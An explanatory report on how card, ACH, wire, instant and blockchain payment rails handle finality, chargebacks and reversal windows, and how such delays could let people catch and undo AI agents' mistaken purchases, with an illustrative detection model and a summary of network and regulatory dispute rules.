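# Settlement delays, chargebacks and reversal windows as safeguards for AI agent payments

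## How a payment becomes final and where it can be stopped

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions for a person or firm. Some agents now make payments, and they sometimes buy the wrong thing. Whether anyone can correct the mistake depends partly on the payment rail, the system that moves the money, such as a card network or a blockchain. Each rail has its own point of finality, after which nobody can revoke a transfer under its rules. A card purchase can be reversed months later, while an instant bank transfer becomes final within seconds.

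Suppose a traveler tells an agent to book a refundable hotel room for three nights. The agent finds the same room at $600 refundable and $540 non-refundable, and books the cheaper rate on the traveler's credit card. In a similar invented case from the law firm Morgan Lewis's *AI Concierge Services* (2026), a bot books a non-refundable hotel in Naples, Florida, for a traveler whose flight is to Rome, and the traveler finds out only when the confirmations arrive.

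### The hotel booking, step by step

The easiest place to stop the $540 payment is before any message reaches a bank. Morgan Lewis suggests that for non-refundable bookings the service could make the user confirm the destination, dates, number of travelers, total price and cancellation terms. Many consumer services still leave this step to a person. Constantin reports in *Hotels are moving into ChatGPT, but not the payment* (2026) that when Radisson and Motel 6 launched ChatGPT apps in July 2026, both sent travelers to the hotel company's own website to complete the booking. She cites Accenture research in which only 9% of people wanted AI to buy for them. Two months later, Sataua described the same reluctance in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (2026), while the card networks were building ways for agents to pay.

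Software can make this check too. In November 2026 Mastercard and three other companies announced a live test in which an agent searched for, booked, paid for and ticketed a flight. According to FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026), the traveler first approved the specific booking and amount. A Mastercard system tied that approval to the transaction, and the payment could not proceed unless the two matched. The approval works as a mandate, a signed record of what the user has allowed the agent to buy. This kind of check can only catch differences in what the mandate records. If the traveler approved "this hotel, three nights, up to $600" but the mandate doesn't record cancellation terms, the $540 room passes the check whatever its cancellation terms are.

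The next step is authorization, the approval of the payment before money moves. The hotel's system sends the card details through the network to the traveler's bank. *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions* (Herbst-Murphy, 2013), which reports a briefing by Mastercard officials to Federal Reserve analysts, describes this step. Automated tests check that the card is valid, that the account is open and in good standing, and that it has enough available credit. Fraud controls also run along the route. Mastercard said its network's average response time in 2012 was 130 milliseconds. The bank can decline the payment at this point, but none of these tests checks the hotel room's cancellation terms. The bank approves the payment and sets aside $540 of the traveler's credit.

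No money has moved yet. The hotel adds the approved transaction to a batch and sends the batch to its bank, typically at least once a day. Until it sends the batch, the hotel can still reverse the authorization, and the traveler's bank then has to release the credit. The traveler and the agent can't reverse it themselves and would have to persuade the hotel to do so.

The next step is clearing, the exchange and matching of transaction records. The network sorts the transactions by the cardholders' banks and calculates what each bank owes or is due. If the hotel and its bank have submitted the transaction on time, the network's rules require the traveler's bank to honor it. This is why calling the bank about a "pending" charge often doesn't help. The bank has already approved the charge, even though it looks unfinished on the screen.

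The next step is settlement, the transfer that discharges the obligation. Card networks settle in net amounts, so the traveler's bank pays the $540 as part of a lump sum covering all its cardholders. Most of the money moves within a few hours of the daily cutoff. The traveler's bank matches the cleared record to the earlier authorization, releases the credit it had reserved and posts $540 to the account. According to Herbst-Murphy, most merchants have their money within 24 hours of submitting their transactions.

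The traveler can still get the money back in two ways. The hotel can choose to give a refund. If it doesn't, the traveler can ask for a chargeback, in which the cardholder's bank takes the money back from the merchant's bank under network rules, for permitted reasons and within time limits. The network leaves the original settlement in place, subtracts the amount from what the hotel's bank receives in a later settlement and credits the traveler's bank. The hotel can contest the claim. The permitted reasons that Herbst-Murphy mentions include duplicate processing, goods that never came and goods that were not as described. A room that the hotel accurately described as non-refundable fits none of these very well.

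People have already had this problem without an agent. In a case before the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, a customer had booked the wrong hotel by mistake. Her card issuer, Capital One, refused to refund her, saying that the payment was not fraudulent and that a non-refundable booking gave it no valid chargeback. The Banking Ombudsman's *Bank failed to act on valid grounds for seeking refund* (2025) describes a New Zealand case in which a customer selected a $201 room with free cancellation. When she confirmed, the booking changed to two rooms priced in US dollars, costing her NZ$481.85 in all. She asked her bank the same day to block the transaction. The bank later declined to start a chargeback and told her it had no dispute rights, but the ombudsman found that she did have valid grounds. At first sight, an agent that picks the wrong rate looks more like the British case, where the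 customer made the mistake herself, than the New Zealand one, where the details changed at confirmation.

*A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems*, from the CPMI, a committee of central banks, defines final settlement as an irrevocable and unconditional transfer and describes it as "a legally defined moment." The $540 payment becomes final between the two banks when it settles, but for the traveler it becomes final only when the last right to a chargeback has lapsed. The later point is the one that matters for undoing an agent's mistake.

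Getting the money back also doesn't by itself cancel the booking, and the hotel may still have a contractual claim to its $540. Morgan Lewis points out that refunding the original charge does little to help if a last-minute replacement room costs three times as much.

### Hold, settlement lag and reversal window

People often confuse three different periods because a payment looks unfinished from the outside during each one.

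A hold is a pause before a payment, or access to the money, is released. If the traveler's agent had to wait an hour between choosing the room and sending the card details, the traveler could cancel in that hour without asking anyone, and at worst would lose the rate. The credit that a bank sets aside at authorization is also called a hold, but its purpose is nearly the opposite. It ensures that the money is there when the hotel collects, and nobody uses the interval to recheck the purchase.

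*Settlement lag*, an entry on ACT Wiki, a reference site for corporate treasurers, defines the term as the time between concluding a trade and the final exchange of the asset for payment. For example, if an agent told to buy 100 shares buys 1,000 on a Monday in the US, the trade settles on Tuesday, one business day later, which traders write as T+1. The owner spots the error on Monday evening, before any money or shares have changed hands, but has no general right to cancel. By then the trade is with a central counterparty, an institution that becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, and the owner owes it payment. The owner can use the time before settlement to find the cash and limit the damage by selling the extra 900 shares, taking any gain or loss from price changes since the purchase.

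A reversal window is a period after the money has moved during which a named party has the right to have the transaction undone, usually only for certain reasons. The payee may already have spent the money, so someone on the payee's side has to guarantee the repayment. With cards, this is the merchant's bank. A recall is much weaker because it is only a request to the receiving side to return a completed payment, and the receiving side may refuse or find the account empty.

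How useful a delay is for catching an agent's error depends on who can do what during it, as well as on its length. Ten minutes in which the traveler can cancel freely may be more useful than two days of settlement lag.

### Push and pull payments

Rails also differ in who initiates the transfer. In a push payment, such as a wire, instant transfer or cryptocurrency payment, the payer sends the money. In a pull payment, such as a direct debit, the payee collects it with permission the payer gave earlier. *Push Payments*, a glossary entry from the payment company PXP, also classes ordinary card purchases and subscriptions as pull payments, because the merchant's bank collects the authorized amount from the cardholder's account. The US automated clearing house (ACH), which carries much of the country's payroll and bill payments, handles both kinds.

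Pull payments need to be reversible because the payee can collect too much, collect twice or keep collecting after the permission has ended. A push payment starts from the payer's own instruction, so there has been less reason to build in a right to reverse it. This suits agents poorly, because an agent that pays by push is the sender, and the rail treats a payment with the wrong amount or account as what the payer ordered.

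The buyer may not know which rail a purchase used. Hwang (2025), in *Pay-by-Bank and the Merchant Payments Use Case*, a Federal Reserve note, examines checkout services that let shoppers pay a merchant directly from a bank account. In mid-2025 most of these services settled over ACH, but Hwang expected more to move to instant rails, and Walmart was planning an instant version. The same checkout button could then start either an ACH payment, which the buyer's bank can send back, or an instant payment, which nobody can send back. Hwang also found that some services did not make clear whether a customer with a dispute should contact the bank, the merchant or the intermediary.

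The times below are typical ones.

| Rail | Push or pull | Time to finality | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | Pull | Settles in a day or so; open to chargeback for months | The cardholder's bank, for permitted reasons; the merchant, by refund |
| ACH debit | Pull | Settles the same or next business day; open to return for days or about two months, depending on the reason | The payer's bank |
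| Wire | Push | At once, when the system processes it | No one; the sender's bank can ask for a recall |
| Instant transfer | Push | Seconds | No one; the sender's bank can ask for the money back |
| US share trade | Neither: shares against cash | One business day (T+1) | Neither side alone; the exchange can cancel some clearly erroneous trades |
| Bitcoin | Push | About an hour by common convention; the risk of reversal shrinks but never reaches zero | No one; the recipient can send a new payment back |
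| Ethereum | Push | About 15 minutes | No one; the recipient can send a new payment back |

Speed and finality are separate properties, although instant transfers have both. The Federal Reserve's *Fast, faster, instant payments* explains that on instant rails, the payer's bank sends final funds to the payee's bank along with the payment message, seconds before the payee can use the money. Wires are much older and equally hard to undo. The Federal Reserve describes settlement on Fedwire, its wire service, as "immediate, final and irrevocable." A same-day ACH debit also moves quickly, but the payer's bank can still return it.

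### Tight and loose coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow's distinction between tight and loose coupling describes this difference between rails, though he was thinking mostly of reactors and chemical plants. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, he argued that some systems will have serious accidents however hard their operators try. These systems are complex, so small failures interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so a failure spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* lists the marks of tight coupling: processing cannot wait, the steps come in a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary on a US patient-safety site, describes a tightly coupled process as one that has to finish within a certain period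 once it starts. Loosely coupled systems tolerate delay and substitution, and they tend to have buffers of time, stock or spare capacity that keep a failure in one step from reaching the next. The operators of a dam, which is simple but tightly coupled, may understand a failure and still be unable to stop it. Perrow classes a university as complex but loosely coupled, partly because it can retract or delay a mistaken decision.

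A reversible payment is more loosely coupled in the same sense, because for a while someone can undo a mistake before later steps depend on it. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, credit the safety of air traffic control to the same kind of slack, since controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to correct their own errors in time. Hwang notes something similar about payments. When a system settles later, customers may never notice an operational failure if someone fixes it before settlement. But a hotel that may face chargebacks cannot fully count on money it already has, and Perrow himself associates tight coupling with economy and speed. In Perrow's terms, one wrong hotel room is also an ordinary component failure rather than a "normal accident". Coupling should matter more where agents pay and trade with one another and one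 agent's error becomes the next one's input. The air traffic comparison also depends on a controller who is watching the screen, and a reversal window gives no protection if nobody looks at the payment before it closes.

The traveler might see the word "non-refundable" in the confirmation within a minute, or might find out three weeks later when trying to cancel. Detection time is the time between the mistaken transaction and when someone able to act notices it. The evidence has to show how often this is shorter than the time the payment rail allows for stopping or reversing a payment, and whether the person who notices has any right to undo a purchase that the agent had permission to make.

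## Theory: when a delay before finality reduces losses

A delay would help the traveler with the wrong hotel room only if three conditions hold. Someone has to notice the mistake before the window closes. Someone also needs the right to undo the payment and a practical way to do it. And the money or the goods must still be recoverable.

Whether anyone notices an error in time depends on when they check the account as well as on the length of the window. Suppose a small firm's bank holds every payment for 24 hours, and the firm's bookkeeper reviews the account on Friday mornings. If the firm's agent pays a $400 invoice twice and sends the duplicate on a Thursday afternoon, the bookkeeper catches it before the hold ends. A duplicate sent on a Monday goes through on Tuesday, three days before she sees it.

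Someone may notice a mistaken payment quickly and still have no right to undo it. The owner whose agent bought 1,000 shares instead of 100 noticed the same evening but couldn't cancel. In other cases the right exists, but whoever notices the mistake has no way to use it. For example, a warehouse clerk sees a confirmation for 40 chairs instead of 4, but only the finance director can stop a payment, and she is on a long flight. The same problem arises when a monitoring program can flag a payment but doesn't have permission to cancel it.

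The money may be gone by the time the payer tries to recover it. If an agent sends an apartment deposit to a stranger's account, for example, the stranger may withdraw it overnight, before the payer asks for it back. With goods and services, a reversal can simply move the loss to the seller. If an agent rents $300 of cloud computing by mistake and the job has already run, a reversal returns $300 to the buyer, but the seller can't recover the computing time, so the two together are no better off.

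Because all three conditions have to hold, moderate weaknesses compound. If people notice 80% of errors in time, have a way to undo 80% of those, and can still recover the money in 80% of those cases, they get back only about half of what they lost.

### A simple model of detection

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. Let W be the length of the window in hours, and let F(W) be the share of errors that someone has noticed within W hours. Let p be the share of payments that are wrong, L the average loss from a wrong one, and r the share of noticed errors that someone can still reverse and recover. The expected gain per payment from having the window is then

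p × L × r × F(W) − C(W) − X(W)

where C(W) is the cost of the delay and X(W) is the cost of wrongful reversals, in which a payer undoes a payment that was correct.

The simplest choice for F is the exponential distribution, F(W) = 1 − e^(−W/m), where m is the average detection time. It assumes that an unnoticed error is equally likely to be discovered in the next hour however long it has already gone unnoticed. Real discoveries probably cluster around events like a delivery or a monthly statement, so the results are only rough estimates. If detection takes 24 hours on average, a one-hour window catches about 4% of errors, a 24-hour window 63% and a 72-hour window 95%. A window as long as the average detection time therefore still misses more than a third of errors.

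These percentages measure errors noticed, not money recovered, and the money may leave the payee's account before anyone asks for it back. Suppose the payee spends it after a random time that also averages 24 hours. The payee is then as likely to spend the money before the payer notices the error as after, so the payer recovers at most half of the money on average, however long the window. This limit applies to a recall, but not to a hold or a card chargeback.

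The table compares these cases with one in which a program checks every payment and catches 80% of the errors within a minute, leaving a person to find the rest at the same pace as before.

| Window | A person notices, after 24 hours on average | The same, but the payee spends the money after 24 hours on average | Software catches 80% within a minute, a person finds the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4% | 4% | 81% |
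| 24 hours | 63% | 43% | 93% |
| 72 hours | 95% | 50% | 99% |

If 0.5% of $100 payments are wrong and each wrong payment loses the full $100, errors cost an average of 50 cents per payment. A 24-hour window saves 63% of that, or about 32 cents, if all the money is recoverable. Waiting that long costs about 1.4 cents in interest at 5% a year, much less than the window saves.

Wrongful reversals reduce the gain much more. If payers also reverse 1% of their correct payments, through confusion or dishonesty, and each wrongful reversal costs the seller $30 in lost goods and paperwork, that adds another 30 cents per payment on average and cancels nearly the whole gain.

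### One agent making many payments

Software can make payments much faster than a person can check them. An agent that makes 1,000 payments an hour and gets 0.5% of them wrong will make about 120 errors in 24,000 payments over a day. A clerk with the same error rate who makes 40 payments a day would make about one error per working week.

The 120 errors may have a single cause, such as a misread currency on a supplier's price list that makes the agent overpay every invoice from that supplier. An owner who finds one error can then quickly find the others and reverse those still inside the window. If the owner discovers the problem after ten hours, a 24-hour window covers all 50 wrong payments. If discovery takes 72 hours, there are 360 wrong payments, and only the most recent 120 are still reversible. Averaged over the detection times in the exponential model, the owner can reverse about 76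 of 120 errors with a 24-hour window and about five with a one-hour window, the same 63% and 4% as before.

The owner also has to identify the wrong payments, because reversing everything inside the window would undo 199 correct payments for every wrong one and do considerable harm to suppliers who were not at fault.

Automatic checking helps mainly because it moves detection to the start of the window. In the table, a one-hour hold with automatic checking protects better than a 24-hour hold without it. Almost all of that protection comes in the first minute, and the other 59 minutes add less than one percentage point. So if a check runs quickly, a very short hold leaves enough time to act on its findings.

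Checks produce false alarms, though. If the program also flags 1% of correct payments, each hour it flags about ten correct payments and four wrong ones. Someone has to review the flagged payments before the hold expires, or the owner has to accept that most blocked payments were correct.

The program also can't detect some errors because it lacks the relevant information, such as the cancellation terms missing from the traveler's mandate. A checker that uses the same AI model as the agent and reads the same confusing web page may well repeat the agent's mistake. For errors like these, F is the same as it would be without the software.

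A delay only postpones the loss if nobody reviews payments during it. Suppose the agent makes its five errors an hour, nobody reviews anything until money leaves the account, and someone notices the problem 24 hours after the first wrong payment leaves. Without a hold, 120 wrong payments have left by then. With a 24-hour hold, the first wrong payment leaves a day later, so someone notices the problem a day later too, at hour 48. By then the agent has made 240 wrong payments. The owner cancels the 120 still on hold, but the other 120 have left, the same number as without the hold.

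If the delay is a settlement lag in which the owner can't cancel, all 240 payments go through and the delay doubles the loss. The remedy in both cases is to notify the owner when the agent commits to a payment instead of when the money moves.

### What waiting costs

Economists who study payments have mostly treated delay as a cost. In a primer on real-time payments, the International Center for Law & Economics (2023) explains that fast, final payments make mistakes, theft and fraud harder to detect and correct, while delay exposes the recipient to counterparty risk, the risk that the other side will not pay. It adds that delay has an opportunity cost because neither side can use the money in the meantime.

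For shares and other assets with moving prices, counterparty risk grows roughly with the square root of the time to settlement. If a buyer fails before settlement, the seller has to find another buyer at the new price, so the seller's likely loss depends on how far the price has moved. When daily price changes are independent, their variances add, so the typical size of the total move grows with the square root of the number of days. A share that typically moves 2% in a day moves about 2.8% in two days and 4% in four. With a fixed dollar debt, such as a $540 hotel bill, the hotel is exposed to the full amount from the start, but the chance that something goes wrong with the payer grows with time.

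Delay also increases the number of trades that are open at once. When the SEC, the US securities regulator, shortened the settlement cycle to two days in 2017, it argued that there would be fewer unsettled trades and less time exposed to each. Clearing houses cover this exposure by collecting collateral, called margin, which their members can't use for anything else. *Optimal Settlement Speed*, a post on the economics blog Money and Banking, cites an estimate from DTCC, which runs US share settlement, that moving from two-day to one-day settlement would cut the volatility part of margin by 41%. The square-root rule alone would give 29%, and the drop in open trades may account for some of the difference. The post still expresses doubt that real-time settlement is a good aim.

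Price gaps between cryptocurrency exchanges give a direct measure of the cost of waiting for settlement. A trader who sees Bitcoin selling for less on one exchange than on another can buy it on the first and sell it on the second, but the gap may close while the blockchain confirms the transfer. In *Building Trust Takes Time* (2018), Hautsch, Scheuch and Voigt estimated that the gap that can persist because of this risk grew by an average of 7 basis points, or 0.07%, for each extra confirmation an exchange required. They also note that a marketplace can let traders skip the wait by taking on the counterparty risk, and its cost, itself.

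Sellers respond to reversible payments as well. A shop that earns $3 on each $100 sale would earn $300 on a hundred sales, but it loses $100 of that if one of the hundred buyers reverses the payment and keeps the goods. The shop can raise its prices by about 1%, refuse some customers or hold back the goods until the reversal window closes. Holding back does no harm for a hotel stay three weeks away, and it makes recovery easier because the seller hasn't provided anything yet. It doesn't work for a taxi ride, or for data that a program buys one request at a time, because the buyer needs these right away.

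Kahn and Roberds (2002) explain more generally why payees want finality, starting with debt that one person can pass on to another as payment. Suppose a baker owes a miller $500, and the miller pays a farmer with the baker's IOU. The farmer will accept it at full value only if the baker can't later refuse to pay because of a quarrel with the miller over bad flour. Finality rules determine who bears the loss when someone in such a chain defaults, which makes the IOU usable as money. In a related working paper, Kahn and Roberds (2001) show that such transferable debt has advantages over simple chains of credit. A supplier that uses an agent's payment to pay its own suppliers is in a similar position to the farmer.

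The 2002 article deals with mistakes more directly than the other economic models here. In a second model, of modern payment systems, Kahn and Roberds treat how final a payment should be as a trade-off between the benefits of finality and the cost of an erroneous or fraudulent transfer. This trade-off has the same form as the detection model above and suggests that different kinds of payment should have different rules, as they do in practice. Gillette and Walt, in *Uniformity and Diversity in Payment Systems*, observe that US law treats erroneous payments and reversibility differently for checks, cards, wires and letters of credit, and that this variety looks counterproductive on its face because it can confuse users. Using the trade-off to set a delay in hours for any of these systems would still require knowing how quickly payers notice errors.

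SIFMA, the US trade association for securities firms, argues in *T+0?* for keeping some delay because trades fail to settle when people enter wrong settlement instructions or trade details or make other errors, and staff need time to repair them. Same-day settlement would leave little or no time for this. SIFMA represents firms that would have to pay for the change, but the argument is plausible. Delay helps most when the two sides' records disagree, because the mismatch alerts both sides and both want to fix it. It helps less when an agent buys 1,000 shares instead of 100, because the records match and the seller is content with the trade.

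### Models of the best settlement speed

Khapko and Zoican (2020), in *How Fast Should Trades Settle?*, ask how long a buyer and a dealer should agree to wait before settling a trade. The dealer often sells a security it does not yet own. If a seller turns up before settlement, the dealer buys the security from them. Otherwise, the dealer must borrow it to deliver. The dealer passes the expected cost of borrowing on to the buyer. A longer delay gives a seller more time to turn up, but an impatient buyer values a late delivery less.

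The formulas are in the *Online Appendix*. If the security is worth θ to the buyer, borrowing costs c, sellers arrive at rate λ and the buyer discounts the future at rate δ, the buyer's expected gain from waiting τ days is e^(−δτ) × (θ − c × e^(−λτ)). It is largest at

τ = (1/λ) × ln[c(δ + λ) / (δθ)]

or at zero if that expression is negative. With some invented numbers, suppose that the security is worth $100 to the buyer, borrowing costs $2, a seller arrives once a day on average and the buyer discounts by 1% a day. The best delay is then about 17 hours. If borrowing costs less than about $1, immediate settlement is best. More volatile securities cost more to borrow, which lengthens the best delay.

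Khapko and Zoican's main result is that flexible penalties for late delivery can reduce the best agreed delay to zero. The dealer borrows when borrowing is cheap and otherwise pays a penalty and delivers late. Some trades therefore still settle late, and this tolerated lateness gives the dealer the flexibility that a longer agreed delay would have provided.

Traders get a worse outcome when dealers must always borrow to deliver on time. Whoever settles first borrows at the lowest cost, so each buyer tries to settle before the other, and both can end up settling immediately when they would have done better to wait. The delay traders choose under competition is therefore poor evidence of how much delay would be useful to them. In *"Smart" Settlement*, an earlier version of the theory, traders are better off with a single settlement time for each security than with a separate time for every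 trade. When each trade sets its own time, dealers specialize in contracts with either high or low default risk, compete less on price and earn more.

In this theory, a delay is useful because a seller may arrive during it. The theory assumes that every buyer wants the security and quantity they ordered, so nobody uses the delay to discover a mistaken order. Adding the detection of mistaken orders as a second benefit would lengthen the best delay, but only for buyers who have a right to cancel.

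*Blockchain-based Settlement for Asset Trading* (Chiu and Koeppl, 2018) is closer to the subject because people in its model sometimes want to undo trades. A trade creates a gain V0 because the buyer values the asset more than the seller does. Their valuations may swap at a random time, and a trade that settles after the swap creates a loss of V0 instead. If swaps arrive at rate λ and the trade settles after time T, the expected gain is (2e^(−λT) − 1) × V0, minus fees, so it falls as the delay grows.

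After a swap, both sides would be better off cancelling, but in the model the trade settles anyway. If they could cancel by agreement, the expected gain would be e^(−λT) × V0, which is higher than without cancellation for any positive delay. The gain still falls as T grows, because the model assumes the trade was good when made, so a delay can only make it worse. If the trade was a mistake from the start, a delay gives someone a chance to discover that.

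Chiu and Koeppl treat undoing a trade as an attack. On the kind of blockchain they study, computers called miners compete to add new blocks of transactions. A trader who regrets a deal after the price has moved can try to win that competition and record a version of the blockchain that omits the deal. To make this unprofitable, the system has to pay miners enough to keep honest competition intense. The money comes from fees, and traders pay fees to settle early only if early settlement is scarce, so the blockchain can't be arbitrarily fast.

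Chiu and Koeppl fitted the model to the US corporate bond market. With a new block every five minutes, settlement took 148 minutes on average and cost $34 on a $1 million trade. With larger blocks every 27 minutes, it took 27 minutes and cost about $6. Investors gained 1 to 4 basis points, or $100 to $400 per $1 million, compared with settlement after two business days. Chiu and Koeppl concede in a footnote that these figures are upper bounds, partly because delay can benefit investors.

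The gain from speed can be roughly compared with the cost of mistakes. Suppose again that 0.5% of trades are mistakes. When an agent buys the wrong bond, the owner can usually resell it, so suppose the loss is 3% of the bond's value. Mistakes then cost an average of $150 per $1 million traded, and even a delay that caught all of them would be worth less than most of Chiu and Koeppl's range. If the agent instead pays the wrong person and loses everything, mistakes cost $5,000 per $1 million, and a delay that caught a tenth of them would be worth more than the whole gain from speed. Results about securities may therefore not apply to ordinary payments, where a mistake can lose the full amount.

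Their treatment of reversals does not allow honest corrections. An owner fixing an agent's error takes the same action as a trader escaping a bad bet, and the system blocks both. Any real right of reversal has to distinguish between them, usually by requiring reasons and evidence, and this takes time and money that would be counted in X(W) in the detection model.

Faster settlement can also change how financial distress spreads between firms. In *Settlement Speed and Financial Stability*, Capponi and Chang (2025) model a network of firms that owe one another money, each with a limited cash buffer. A longer delay leaves more time for a shock to hit before payments settle, but it also gives firms more time to raise cash and to net their debts, cancelling what they owe against what others owe them. According to figures the paper cites, netting at the main US clearing house for shares reduces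 about $2 trillion of daily trades to $35 billion of actual settlement.

In Capponi and Chang's model, faster settlement makes a crisis less likely but more severe. The best speed depends on who owes whom. Faster settlement can help when firms form a ring, each owing the next, and hurt when every firm owes every other. The best speed gets slower when cash becomes harder to raise. The delay is similar to Perrow's idea of slack between tightly coupled steps, though Capponi and Chang study bankruptcies and explicitly exclude ordinary settlement failures that people later resolve.

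A delay that suits netting may be far too short for catching errors. Capponi and Chang cite McLaughlin's estimate that settlement on a distributed ledger could get up to 90% of the benefit of netting with a ten-minute window. If people take 24 hours on average to notice a mistake, they would notice 0.7% of mistakes within ten minutes.

### Why the average detection time is not enough

The percentages in the detection model depend on F, and the 24-hour average detection time behind them is invented. Even a correct average would not determine how long a window should be. Suppose the owner discovers 90% of errors after half an hour, by reading a receipt the agent sends, and the other 10% after about ten days, when a statement arrives. The average is still about 24 hours, but a one-hour window now catches 90% of the errors instead of 4%, and extending it to 72 hours catches no more. A designer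 who knew only the average could choose a window that is far too short or needlessly long.

Detection times are also hard to measure because a firm's records include only the errors that somebody noticed. An agent may overpay every invoice by 2% without anyone finding out, and leaving out such cases makes detection look faster than it is. To find them, the firm would have to audit a sample of payments that nobody has complained about. It would also have to measure each kind of error separately, since people probably notice a missing $5,000 sooner than a missing cancellation clause.

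A reversal window may itself make owners slower to check payments. An owner who can reverse a payment for a month has less reason to check it today, so detection times measured on a rail with instant finality could underestimate those on a rail with chargebacks. Theory predicts the direction of this effect but not its size.

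## Rule texts: what card and ACH reversals allow

The length of a reversal window is easy to look up because card networks, the ACH network and US regulators publish their rules, but how quickly owners notice an agent's mistake is hard to measure. Many windows are long. A cardholder's bank usually has 120 days to start a chargeback, and a consumer's bank has 60 days to send back an unauthorized ACH debit. But within each window, a payment can be reversed only for certain reasons, and someone has to fund the refund.

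### A card chargeback, step by step

Suppose an agent uses its owner's Visa card to order a $300 office chair for delivery on March 1, and the chair never arrives. The seller doesn't answer emails, so the owner calls the bank that issued the card.

The bank first decides whether the complaint fits a permitted reason. Visa's merchant guidelines divide these reasons into four categories of numbered conditions. A chair that never arrives, for example, falls under condition 13.1, goods or services not received. Mastercard uses four-digit reason codes for much the same problems, and Chargeblast's *The Ultimate Mastercard Chargeback Guide* lists the main ones.

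| Kind of dispute | Visa category | Main Mastercard code | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 10 | 4837 | The cardholder did not make or approve the purchase |
| Authorization | 11 | 4808 | The seller charged the card after the bank declined it |
| Processing error | 12 | 4834, including the older 4831 | The seller charged twice, or charged the wrong amount |
| Consumer dispute | 13 | 4853 | The goods never came, or differed from the description |

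A single fraud code, 4837, made up 41% of Mastercard chargebacks in 2024, according to *Mastercard transactions chargeback reason codes*, a guide from the payment processor Elavon. The processing-error category mostly covers sellers' mistakes, and no category covers a buyer who ordered the wrong thing. Whether an agent's purchase could count as unauthorized is a separate legal question.

The bank also checks the deadline. Visa's rulebook (2024) allows 120 calendar days from the processing date for the main kinds of card fraud and 75 days for authorization problems. For goods that never came, the count can start later. Visa's *Updates and Clarifications to Dispute Rule Language*, a 2021 bulletin, describes the limit when a seller has gone bankrupt as 120 days from the last date the buyer expected delivery, and at most 540 days from processing. Counting from March 1, the owner of the missing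 chair has until June 29. Chargeflow, a company that handles disputes for merchants, lists the same two limits. Mastercard's limits are similar, at 90 to 120 days for most codes, according to the vendor guide *Mastercard Chargeback Reason Codes*.

If the complaint qualifies, the bank usually gives the owner a provisional $300 credit, which it can take back later. The bank then files the dispute in Visa's system. The network moves $300 from the seller's bank to the owner's bank, and the seller's bank deducts it from the seller's account.

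The seller's bank has 30 days to reply with evidence, such as a delivery record, and the reply moves the $300 back to that bank. If the owner still says the chair never came, the owner's bank has 30 days to challenge the reply. The seller's bank then has 30 days to answer, and the owner's bank then has 10 days to ask Visa to arbitrate. The case can take 100 days to reach Visa. A bank that misses a deadline loses the amount the other bank holds at that point.

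During a fraud dispute, the owner's bank keeps the money. The seller gets it back only if the owner's bank accepts the seller's evidence, or if the seller's bank takes the case to arbitration and Visa rules for the seller. Visa's list of acceptable evidence includes delivery to an address that matched the card's records, proof that someone in the cardholder's household made the purchase, and earlier undisputed purchases with the same login, device and email address.

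This procedure suits single purchases. Visa requires a separate dispute for each transaction, and one arbitration case can combine at most ten. An owner who finds 120 mistaken card payments by the same agent would need 120 disputes, even if one misread price list caused them all.

### The separate rights under Regulation Z

A chargeback is a claim by one bank against another under the card network's rules. Cardholders depend on their bank to make the claim, and the bank may make a mistake, as the New Zealand bank did when it told its customer she had no dispute rights. US consumers with credit cards also have rights against their own bank under Regulation Z, the federal rule that implements the Truth in Lending Act, whether or not the network allows a chargeback.

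The most general right covers billing errors, which include unauthorized charges, arithmetical mistakes, and goods that the seller did not deliver as agreed. The bank has to receive the cardholder's written notice within 60 days after sending the first statement that shows the charge. A charge on the first day of a 30-day billing period can therefore be about 90 days old when the right lapses, which is usually before the network's deadline. Once the bank receives the notice, it has to resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, and at most 90 days. The cardholder doesn't have to pay the disputed amount in the meantime.

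Regulation Z limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorized use of a credit card to $50, with no deadline for reporting the use. Use is unauthorized only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority to do so and the cardholder got no benefit from it.

The third right lets a cardholder raise a complaint about the seller, such as a breach of contract, against the bank. Unlike the billing-error rules, it can cover poor quality, but its conditions are narrow. The cardholder must first try in good faith to settle with the seller, and can claim only what is still unpaid on the card. The purchase generally has to exceed $50 and take place in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of home. Where an online purchase takes place is often unclear, and it remains unclear when an agent shops from a remote server.

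Visa protects sellers from certain fraud disputes if they use Visa Secure, which checks the buyer's identity at online checkout. If a thief gets past that check and spends $800, the cardholder still owes at most $50, and the bank bears the rest of the loss because it can't recover the money from the seller.

### ACH returns and reversing entries

On ACH, the payer's options depend on whether the payee pulled the money or the payer pushed it.

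Suppose a software company collects $90 from a customer's bank account by ACH debit. The customer's bank can send the debit back, which is called an ACH return. If the reason is ordinary, such as a closed account or too little money, the return must be available to the software company's bank by the opening of business on the second banking day after settlement. If a consumer states in writing that the debit was unauthorized, the customer's bank has 60 calendar days from settlement. Nacha, which writes the ACH rules, sets the same two periods for returning improper reversals in *Reversals and Enforcement*.

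Businesses generally get only the two-day period, even for unauthorized debits. A bookkeeper who reviews her firm's account on Fridays would be too late to dispute a debit that settled on Monday, because the return has to arrive by Wednesday morning. A consumer who noticed an unauthorized debit that same Friday would still have about eight weeks to dispute it.

Now suppose the firm's agent pushes $4,000 to a supplier instead of $400. The firm can't return the payment, because it sent the money, but it can ask its bank to try to pull the money back with a reversing entry. The entry must reach the supplier's bank within five banking days after the original payment settled. Nacha permits reversals mainly for duplicates, wrong recipients and wrong amounts. Since June 2021 it has also permitted them for some wrong dates, such as when a payment went out later than the sender intended.

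These reasons cover the sender's own mistakes, which card disputes mostly don't, so a reversing entry fits some agent errors better than a chargeback does. But it is much less likely to recover the money. Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024) warns that the receiving bank has no obligation to process a reversing entry and may return it for insufficient funds. The amount must also match the original payment exactly, so the firm has to reverse the full $4,000 and then send the correct $400. If the supplier has already spent $1,000 of the $4,000, the firm can't use a reversing entry to collect the remaining $3,000.

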